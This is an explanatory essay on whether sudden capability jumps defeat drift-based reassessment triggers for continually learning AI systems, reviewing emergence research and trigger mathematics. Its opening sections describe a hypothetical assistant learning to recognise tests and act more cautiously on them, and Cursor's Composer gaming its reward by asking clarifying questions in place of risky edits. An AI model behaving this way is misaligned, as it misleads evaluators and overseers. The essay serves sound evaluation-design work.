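# Do sudden capability jumps defeat reassessment triggers based on gradual drift?

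## What is a drift-based trigger, and how could a jump defeat it?

A reassessment trigger is a rule for deciding when a deployed AI system must be tested again. Developers and government institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, mostly before release. Some systems keep learning after release, so their test results go out of date. Under a drift-based trigger, the operator takes frequent, quick measurements of the system and orders a full reassessment once a measurement differs by more than a set amount from its value at the last full assessment.

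The scheme assumes that a system cannot become much more dangerous while the quick measurement stays close to its old value. Researchers have reported AI abilities that seem to arrive suddenly, over a small change in a model's size or a short stretch of training. If a deployed system can gain a dangerous ability this way, the trigger might fire too late or never.

### How an assessment goes out of date

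For most large language models so far, the developer trains the model, freezes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers), tests it and releases it. Nothing a user types changes the weights. Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that safety assessments depend on this freeze. Users get the same model that the testers examined, so the assessment holds until the developer releases a new version, which can then be tested. The testers may have missed something, but ordinary use does not make their report less accurate.

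This picture is a little idealised. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that let an outsider verify that the model on offer was the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek put ten documented releases behind the same model name, deepseek-chat, over nineteen months. Still, the company made those changes deliberately and knew when they happened.

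A system that keeps learning after release is harder to track. Barez gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses, most of them with good reasons, and it learns to give way. It may also learn to tell formal test questions from normal requests, and answer the test questions more cautiously. All of this happens without anyone attacking it. Knowing more about exploits is a change in capability (what the system can do), while giving way more often is a change in propensity (what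 it tends to do). Learning to recognise tests is a worse problem for anyone designing a trigger, because it makes the measurement itself unreliable.

At least one commercial coding assistant already comes close to CodeBot, although Barez thought that continual learning in the most advanced models was still some way off. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns the users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts the weights and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass a set of tests for significant regressions. This is a reasonable way to check a product, but tests for lost abilities could miss a new one, such as a talent for writing exploits.

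Cursor's monitoring caught one drift. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate started to fall. The team noticed and changed the reward. This was an easy case for monitoring because the team was directly tracking the behaviour it cared about.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) write that running the full assessment after every update would be ideal but is infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that there could be at least as many models as users. One copy might work in a pharmaceutical company and slowly pick up knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which no audit before release could have found.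 Barez adds that constant testing becomes part of what the system learns from, so it may learn to pass tests.

Barez proposes "drift bounds", under which regulators would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state. If it strayed too far, a new evaluation would start automatically. The proposal is one of four bullet points, and Barez says that none of the four is fully developed. He does not settle what to measure or how far is too far.

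### Where the learning happens

What to measure depends partly on where the system keeps what it has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning. At the in-context level, the system accumulates information during one session and loses it when the session ends. At the storage level, it writes notes, memories or reusable skills to an external store and reads them back in later sessions, with its weights unchanged. At the parameter level, experience changes the system's weights or other parameters. A product can combine all three levels.

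Their formal description covers every level with a single internal state $z$, which includes the system's past inputs, memories and weights. The system's answer to a query $x$ is drawn from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$. In a frozen system, $z$ stays at its starting value, so the distribution of answers to a given query never changes. In a learning system, $z$ changes from turn to turn, so the same query can get a different kind of answer in June than in March.

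Barez uses a narrower definition that counts only changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. That difference matters for repair, but the wider definition is more useful for a trigger, since learning through storage is already an ordinary product feature. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, mentions ChatGPT's memory of its users and the notes that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes on users' preferences and feedback. A trigger that measured distance in the weights would read zero for such a system, however much it had learned through its notes.

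Measuring the store instead has the opposite problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a changed store does not show that experience has durably changed later behaviour. One good note might greatly change what the system can do, even though a thousand others may make no difference. So it makes sense to measure behaviour.

### The trigger, stated formally

Let time 0 be the last full assessment. Let $m(t)$ be the monitored metric, the cheap measurement, and let $\delta$ be the permitted drift. The trigger fires when

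$$|m(t) - m(0)| > \delta.$$

Let $c(t)$ be the dangerous capability, which only a full assessment measures properly, and let $\theta$ be the danger threshold, the level of $c(t)$ at which the system needs stronger safeguards. Nothing in the definition connects $m$ to $c$, so the designer of the trigger has to supply that connection, and most of the problems arise in doing so.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, provides a simple candidate for the metric. The operator gives each version the same set of requests and records whether the system answers, abstains, passes the case to a human or authorises an action. The drift between two consecutive versions is the share of requests on which the type of response differs. To make this a drift-based trigger, the operator would compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that many small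 changes add up.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) designed a more elaborate monitor for AI agents in banks. It converts an agent's written reasoning into numerical vectors and measures how far they have turned from a validated baseline. When this drift exceeds its limit, the agent's status changes without a human decision.

Setting $\delta$ is hard because these systems vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, a common way of calibrating the limit flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that had not drifted. Calibrating it on samples that matched the production statistic removed the false alarms and still caught every agent that had drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running an unchanged system on the same task many times and placing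 the limit outside its normal variation. Both methods are statistically sound, but they base $\delta$ on the noise in the metric. An alarm therefore means that the system has probably changed, but it doesn't show how close the system is to $\theta$.

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. The lead time $L$ is the time from the trigger firing to the system crossing the danger threshold, and it is negative if the trigger fires afterwards. In the worst case the metric passes $\delta$ just after a measurement, and the operator learns of it one whole measurement interval $I$ later. The reassessment then takes a time $R$, and the response, whether that means new safeguards or withdrawing the system, takes a time $S$. The trigger does its job only if

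$$L \geq I + R + S.$$

A company safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a basic version of this idea. Under the framework, the company may run early-warning tests more often, or adjust their alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. The assessment gave the framework 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the company never described the buffer.

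A little algebra shows what a jump does to the lead time. Suppose the metric moves smoothly. Suppose also that the capability can rise by at most $K$ units for each unit of movement in the metric, and by at most $v$ units a day. When the trigger fires, the capability is then no higher than $c(0) + K\delta$, and it still has to climb the rest of the way to $\theta$. So, as long as there is some distance left to climb,

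$$L \geq \frac{\theta - c(0) - K\delta}{v}.$$

A designer who knew $K$ and $v$ could calculate how small $\delta$ has to be, or find that no $\delta$ is small enough. A capability jump is a large rise in what the system can do over a small change in scale, training or experience, and it removes one or both bounds. If the capability jumps while the metric changes gradually, there is no usable $K$. If both jump together, $K$ may be modest, but $v$ is so large that the lead time shrinks towards zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues state a similar smoothness assumption for their proposed monitors, which would forecast a system's behaviour, and they draw on the study of chaotic systems to explain why the assumption might not hold.

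### Missed crossings and late alarms

In a missed crossing, the system passes the danger threshold but the trigger never fires. This could easily happen with the *RADE* statistic because, as *RADE* acknowledges, it cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. If a system answers a question about exploits badly in March and expertly in June, it has answered both times, so the measured drift is zero. The statistic would also miss the same improvement spread evenly over a year, so the failure does not depend on speed, and fixing it requires a better metric.

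Abraham and Bucknall raise a related problem, that providers may optimise for the reference tests while their systems drift in ways those tests don't cover. Under their proposal, behavioural drift alone leads only to updated documentation, while a full re-evaluation requires a measured shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability.

An alarm is late when the trigger fires but the lead time is shorter than $I + R + S$. The system then crosses the threshold before people have finished reassessing it and putting safeguards in place. A better metric may not help, because even a perfect measurement of a sudden jump is made after the jump.

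An early alarm can fail too. Suppose the metric drifts past $\delta$ a month before the jump. The testers reassess the system, find no sign of the ability because it hasn't appeared yet, clear the system, and start measuring drift from a new baseline.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the same two quantities for the full tests: the chance of missing a threshold crossing, and the lag before anyone detects it. They line up tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and let $r(u)$ stand for how sensitive the testing is at severity $u$. Their estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test has shown it to reach, which makes it a lower bound. In the notation used above, the chance that testers have noticed a crossing by the time the capability stands at $c$ is

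$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{\theta}^{c} r(u)\,du\right).$$

This is zero when $c = \theta$. It grows as the system moves further past the threshold, and it grows slowly where tests are sparse. So a system that passes the threshold gradually can go unnoticed for a long time, while one that jumps far past it will probably be detected in the next round of tests, provided that sensitive tests exist at those levels. Testers can get some advance warning by setting an alert level below $\theta$, but a large enough jump removes that warning because the system passes both the alert level and the threshold between one test and the next.

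Drift detection in ordinary machine learning usually deals with a world that changes while the model stays fixed, but the detector receives a stream of numbers whether the world or the model changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines abrupt drift as an instantaneous switch from one distribution to another. In gradual drift, the two distributions coexist for a while as the new one takes over, and in incremental drift, a single distribution keeps evolving.

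Drift detectors handle abrupt changes well. In *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), the same monitor caught 96.2% of both abrupt and gradual drifts, but it needed an average of 77 samples for abrupt drifts and 189 for gradual ones. A drift that began in one part of the data and spread took 1,919. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), detectors missed drift below a narrow range of intensity, and the detection rate rose from about 0% to about 100% across that range. This held in four test environments and with three families of detector.

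So a jump in the monitored metric itself is easy to detect, and the operator will normally see it at the next measurement. But these studies score detectors on how promptly they raise an alarm after a change. An alarm at the instant the drift begins gets the best result on Cerqueira and colleagues' timing score. A drift-based trigger that achieved this on a sudden threshold crossing would give no advance warning.

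Abruptness therefore does harm when the metric misses the jump or when people needed warning beforehand. The need for warning depends on where the system runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it after the next measurement, so the exposure lasts for one measurement interval plus the time it takes to react. If the learning copy is on a user's own computer, a possibility that Wilf-Townsend raises, the developer may be unable to withdraw it.

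### Jumps over scale, training and experience

The word "jump" covers three observations. One is a jump over model scale, where researchers compare finished models of different sizes and find that the larger ones can do something the smaller ones cannot. No single system changed during use. The developer can also test the larger model before release, so this evidence mostly concerns how carefully to examine the next model.

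A jump over training time happens within one network when its performance on some task, measured repeatedly during training, stays flat for a long while and then rises sharply. A jump over experience happens in a deployed system as it accumulates sessions, stored skills or live updates to its weights. It is the only one of these jumps that a drift-based trigger on a deployed system is meant to detect.

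Evidence about one kind of jump is not evidence about another. Results on jumps over training time bear most directly on systems like Composer, whose weights keep changing through further training, though the data and the size of the updates may differ greatly from those in laboratory experiments. These results are much less relevant to an assistant that learns by writing notes to itself, because its weights don't change. Results on jumps with scale are less relevant still, since a deployed system does not usually gain parameters. Direct measurements of learning systems would be better, but the benchmarks that Pacchiardi and colleagues found for failures of in-context and storage-based learning were isolated and limited to specific domains.

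## Are sudden gains with scale real, or made by the metric?

Most research on sudden abilities concerns jumps over model scale. Researchers plot the test scores of similarly built language models against model size or training compute. On most tests the score climbs steadily, but on some it stays at the level of guessing through several sizes and then rises steeply. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether the steep rises come from the models or from the scoring. If the scoring explains them, the designer of a drift-based trigger can monitor a better metric that shows the ability improving gradually before the jump. Otherwise, such a metric may not exist.

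### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. A steep rise in scores does not meet this definition if it could have been predicted that way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recalls that many readers nevertheless took the label to mean that forecasting was hopeless.

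One of their curves shows scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved at about $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion parameters.

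Another curve shows results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers misjudged what more scale would do. They suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault, and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

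These models are long obsolete, and the curves are now historical evidence about how abilities appear. Wei and colleagues also warned that the amount of compute at which an ability appears isn't fixed, because better training data can produce the ability in a smaller model.

Wei and colleagues also recognized that exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden, because it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. They examined six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On these tasks, loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer more probability, improved with model size even among models whose scores were still close to chance. Wei and colleagues thought scoring explained only part of the pattern. Steep rises also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right, and the falling loss did not show where the rise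 would come.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that caveat into a full explanation. Suppose a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, following a power law with constants $N_0$ and $a$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

The probability of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which also rises smoothly. Now let $L$ stand for the number of tokens in the answer, and suppose that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that independence is false, but use it as an approximation. The chance that the whole answer is right is

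$$p^{L} = \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}\right),$$

while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures look like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens halves from each row to the next, so a researcher who counts them sees the same proportional improvement twice, but one who marks whole answers right or wrong sees the pass rate rise from about one in nine to three in five.

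The flat stretch before the rise has a similar explanation. At $p = 0.5$, the model gets all ten tokens right about once in a thousand attempts. On a test with 100 questions, it will score exactly zero about nine times in ten, even though it is already much better than a model that knows nothing. Widely spaced model sizes make it harder to see how performance changes with scale. In the GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could query, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so performance could have risen gradually or suddenly between them.

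The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition as a striking case of sudden improvement. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If the formula above holds, minus the logarithm of accuracy should follow a power law in $N$. The exponent is 0.78 between the two smaller models and 0.93 between the two larger ones, so a single smooth curve passes fairly close to all three points. Extending the line through the two smaller models gives 72% for the largest, not far from its actual 80%. But if the smallest model's true accuracy had been 2%, the same method would have given 56%. An accuracy near zero can be informative, but only if the test is large enough to measure it precisely.

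Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped between the smaller models and the largest. When they scored the same outputs by token edits (the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer), performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

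For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise. The team did have outputs from Google's LaMDA, so they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps they examined disappeared.

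They also deliberately created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small image networks whose average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count rose abruptly at a certain network size. Networks that classified handwritten characters gave a similar result when a set of images counted as correct only if the network got every image in it right.

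### What the metric argument leaves open

The image experiments prove that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose this way. The 92% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because exact match and multiple choice are two of the most common ways to score a test. If most tests use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The GPT-3 and LaMDA comparisons are better evidence because they change the scoring while holding the model or its outputs fixed.

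Berti and colleagues object to several details of Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a combination of task, metric and model family as emergent when its "emergence score" passed 100. This score divides the full range of the results by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues also object to counting token edits in arithmetic. If the right sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure arithmetic skill, but token edits can still be a good measure of how close a model is to getting whole answers right, provided that the count changes steadily before it starts to do so.

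Their strongest objection is that some tasks still show steep rises under partial-credit metrics, including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation from French to English. The translation example is weaker than it seems, because a metric can give partial credit without being linear in the underlying errors. Translation is scored with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference text, and Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate per token changes a little. The other examples need different answers.

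Schaeffer went somewhat further in public than in the paper. He told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent capabilities in large models. The paper allows that language models may have emergent abilities, and says only that some of the reported ones seem to be products of the analysis. Its evidence supports this more cautious claim. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

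### Tipping points in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or compute. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. They had good reason to distrust size, because Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. LLaMA had used less training compute but had trained on more and better-filtered text.

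Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters from scratch on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and ran the copies on twelve tests in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. These followed the same curves, but stayed close to chance on the four harder tests.

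They then checked whether the metric was responsible. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and with the Brier score. The trends in all three measures changed at the same loss. The Brier score had improved somewhat before that point, but only to 0.75, the score for assigning 25% to each of four options. Perhaps the models were assigning less probability to the wrong answers they favored, without yet picking the right ones more often.

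Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. If $\eta$ is the loss at the tipping point and $f$ rises as the loss $\ell$ falls, performance above chance is

$$g(\ell) = \begin{cases} f(\ell) & \text{if } \ell < \eta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls steadily with model size, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. That would account for the kind of curve Wei and colleagues collected.

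This result counts against the view that scoring explains every sudden gain, but the improvement is still not a vertical jump. Scores stay flat until the loss falls below 2.2, then climb gradually. If a reassessment trigger measures drift by loss, the same amount of drift therefore brings no gain in the capability before that point and a moderate gain after it. A designer who knew where the change occurred could allow for it, but one who had seen only the flat part of the curve would have no reason to expect any gain.

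Knowing where the bend is for one model also doesn't tell us where it is for the next, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. And two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do, as Elhady and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that Berti and colleagues describe. The experiment continued the training of two copies of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, one on Basque alone and the other on Basque with 20% English mixed in. By the end, the two predicted Basque text almost equally well. But the mixed copy's test scores jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only copy's scores never showed such a jump.

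The Basque-only copy lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt within the first 2,000 steps. By step 1,000, its weights had also moved about fifteen times as far from their starting values as the other copy's. An operator watching the loss would have seen almost no difference between the copies, while one watching how far the weights had moved would have been more alarmed by the copy that gained less. This was a single model in a particular kind of further training, but it is closer to a deployed system with changing weights than any comparison of finished models.

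Berti and colleagues also describe a transition that showed up in the loss. In 2025 Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them. A similar transition occurred as the models grew, and both were visible in validation loss, which is continuous.

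Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having limited capacity, which training uses for whatever reduces the loss most. In a small model, that is common material, so rare facts are left out. In a larger model, learning more of the common material reduces the loss less, so training begins to use capacity for rare facts. In their theory, the minimum frequency at which a fact is learned falls as $1/M^{\alpha+1}$, where $M$ is the model's size and $\alpha$ is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as size grows. They found similar transitions in a few simple reasoning tasks. If rare technical knowledge relevant to weapons behaves like the biographies, a somewhat larger model trained on the same text could know much more of it. This extrapolates from synthetic data, but it gives a specific reason why a smooth fall in overall loss might not reassure a tester.

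### Two groups of models

Chance could affect all these comparisons, because training is expensive and developers usually train only one model at each size. A single run may turn out unusually well or badly by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used models small enough to train hundreds of times. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

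In one task, the researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with fewer in between. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, one seed produced a curve with a sharp jump and another produced a nearly straight line, even though the data and settings were the same.

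This explains how a steep curve can come from a gradual change. Let $\pi(N)$ be the probability that a model of size $N$ ends up in the successful group, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_f$ be the average scores of successful and failed models. The expected score is

$$\pi(N)\,\mu_s(N) + (1-\pi(N))\,\mu_f(N).$$

In the addition experiments, $\pi$, $\mu_s$ and the overall average mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high once the successful group became the larger one. A developer who trains one model per size gets a single draw from each size's distribution, so the graph jumps whenever consecutive draws come from different groups.

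The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, scoring each answer by the loss on its worst token, which gives a graded version of exact match. One change really was sudden. No model succeeded until the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the parts of a network that relate tokens to one another). Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a typical curve can jump at a size well above the one at which the ability first becomes possible.

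The evidence from real language models is more limited. Training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training with 80 different seeds. The training text mixed news with MMLU-style questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above, and above 20%, all scored roughly at chance or better. The split at 10% was also statistically significant under a continuous loss measure. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 10% mixture did not split in accuracy.

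The split was largely about format. Models near zero had failed to produce a valid multiple-choice answer, while those at 25% had learned to pick an option but not much more. This makes the experiment a poor model of acquiring expert knowledge. It better represents an ability that is partly hidden because the system can't yet express it in a usable form. That also matters for safety, because testers can mistake a failure of format for a lack of knowledge.

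A third experiment avoided this problem. Small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Models with three layers scored around 70% on new sentences where the two rules gave different answers. With six layers, most models consistently applied the grammatical rule and scored 100%, while some consistently applied the word-order rule and scored 0%.

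These findings weaken both sides of the older dispute. Continuous scoring does not always smooth out the jumps, and the size at which one model jumps does not mark the point where the ability becomes possible. A negative test result on one model is therefore weaker evidence about other models of its size than it seems. A developer who retrains a model at the same size, with the same data in a different order, could get an ability that the first version lacked. Something similar might happen with a product in which each user's copy learns separately. If learning splits the copies into two groups, the average over all users could drift smoothly while individual copies jump.

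### Where the dispute stands

In the largest analysis of published results, Sun and Wang (2025) found that none of twelve tests showed the flat stretch and sudden rise of the 2022 graphs. They used two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models on six tests and one with 4,569 models on six harder tests. Scores changed continuously with model size, sometimes in waves, but gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

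This shows that there is no single model size at which capability jumps across the industry. It is weaker evidence about individual models. If each family of models jumps at its own size, or each training run jumps at a size that depends partly on luck, the average over thousands of models will be smooth even though none of them improved smoothly. Zhao and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern.

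Wu and Lo (2024), again as described by Berti and colleagues, offer another explanation for flat stretches. They sorted test questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. These changes cancelled out for a while, so the total stayed level until both scores began to rise, when it rose sharply. The jump showed up in the total score, and a researcher could see it building by looking at each group of questions separately.

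The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the networks' internal workings. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour correspond to a real internal change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments in which language models abruptly acquired abilities such as copying strings, at points in training that varied with the random seed. Larger models acquired these abilities earlier and more often. Jumps within a single training run need separate examination, but the effects of chance and model size match what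 Zhao and colleagues found.

Some researchers would settle the question by looking inside the models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that no score curve, smooth or steep, can show that an ability is emergent. They would call an ability emergent only when the network has reorganised internally so that a simpler mechanism explains the new behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested against it. The standard is sensible for scientists who want to understand the models, but less useful to safety testers, because an old mechanism that has become reliable enough can do as much damage as a new one.

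*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that overall capability has improved steadily with computation and data, whether or not individual abilities appear suddenly, so institutions can plan for the trend. That approach works for a university deciding how to check AI-written papers, because being wrong by a few months does little harm. But a danger threshold concerns one particular ability, and the overall trend doesn't show when a model will reach it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) warns that an ability that appears without earlier signs could move a model into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared.

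### When the harm itself is pass or fail

Even if the metric argument were right about every case, dangerous abilities could still arrive suddenly in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues recognised that the best metric depends on what people care about, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds. Many harmful tasks have a threshold built in. An intruder who has to find a flaw in a network, get in, gain an administrator's rights and copy out the data has stolen nothing until the last step works, so a metric that gives partial credit would be a poor measure of the theft.

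The formula for tokens also applies to steps. If a system completes each of $n$ necessary steps with probability $s$, and failures are independent, it completes the whole task with probability $s^n$. For a ten-step attack, raising $s$ from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of success from 11% to 60%. This jump is mathematically a product of the metric, but the added risk to the victim is real. Partial credit measures how close the system is getting to causing that harm, which exact match measures directly.

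A drift-based trigger works fairly well in this case. Suppose it monitors the success rate per step, $s$, and the danger threshold is a 50% chance of completing a whole ten-step attack. The system reaches that threshold when $s = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.93$. If the last full assessment found $s = 0.80$, the permitted drift must be less than 0.13, with some margin for the time it takes to respond. For a task of $n$ steps, the whole-task success rate can never rise by more than $n$ units for each unit of $s$, which gives the designer the necessary bound on capability gained per unit of drift.

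A designer who tracked only whole attacks could wrongly conclude that the system would never reach the 50% threshold. At $s = 0.80$, the success rate is 11% and the slope of the curve is 1.34. Extending that slope in a straight line gives a success rate of only 38% when every step is perfect. On the real curve, the system reaches 50% after two-thirds of the remaining improvement in $s$.

Longer tasks require a smaller permitted drift. A system at $s = 0.95$ completes a 50-step task 8% of the time, and it reaches 50% at $s = 0.986$, so the permitted drift in $s$ has to be smaller than 0.036. A test of a thousand independent steps has a standard error of about 0.007 at $s = 0.95$. A drift this small is therefore measurable, but only with a large test and careful grading.

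The calculation also assumes that all the steps are about equally hard. Suppose a system performs nine steps with a probability of 0.95 each and almost always fails the tenth, with a probability of 0.01. Its average success rate per step is 0.856, yet it completes the attack less than 1% of the time. If it then learns the tenth step as well as the others, its chance of completing the attack rises to 60%, while the average rises by only 0.094. A trigger that permits a drift of 0.10 would not fire, so it would miss the crossing even though the metric is continuous and gives partial credit. Monitoring each step separately, especially the weakest, would address this. But if the weakest step is a skill that a model either has or lacks, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, its score may still jump with little warning.

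But many real attackers can try again. A system that succeeds in 11% of attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If failures use few resources and go unnoticed, a system becomes dangerous at a much lower level of reliability per step than a single pass-or-fail test suggests. If each failure alerts the defenders or destroys scarce materials, the success rate on a single attempt is a better measure of the danger.

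People can also supply the steps that a system can't manage. Someone with a chemistry degree may need help with only two steps out of ten, so a system that can do just those two is already dangerous in their hands, while a beginner working alone can't use it until it can do nearly all ten. The same gradual improvement can therefore cross the danger threshold early for one user and late for another, and a full assessment has to specify the user before anyone can set $\theta$.

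## Can smooth metrics predict when an ability will appear?

The scoring dispute is about the shape of curves that researchers have already measured. Anyone designing a reassessment trigger has the harder problem of predicting the rest of a curve from its early part. Even a curve that looks smooth once it has been fully measured may have been impossible to extrapolate beforehand.

Suppose two abilities both follow S-shaped curves as training compute grows, and today's model scores 1% on each. With 100 times more compute, one score will reach 50%, while the other, which climbs half as steeply, will reach only 9%. A model with a tenth of today's compute would have scored 0.1% on the steep one and 0.3% on the shallow one. On a 200-question test, those scores average 0.2 and 0.6 correct answers, so both results would usually be zero or one. Today's model gets about two right on each. Although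 both curves are smooth, a tester with these results couldn't tell which ability was about to rise sharply.

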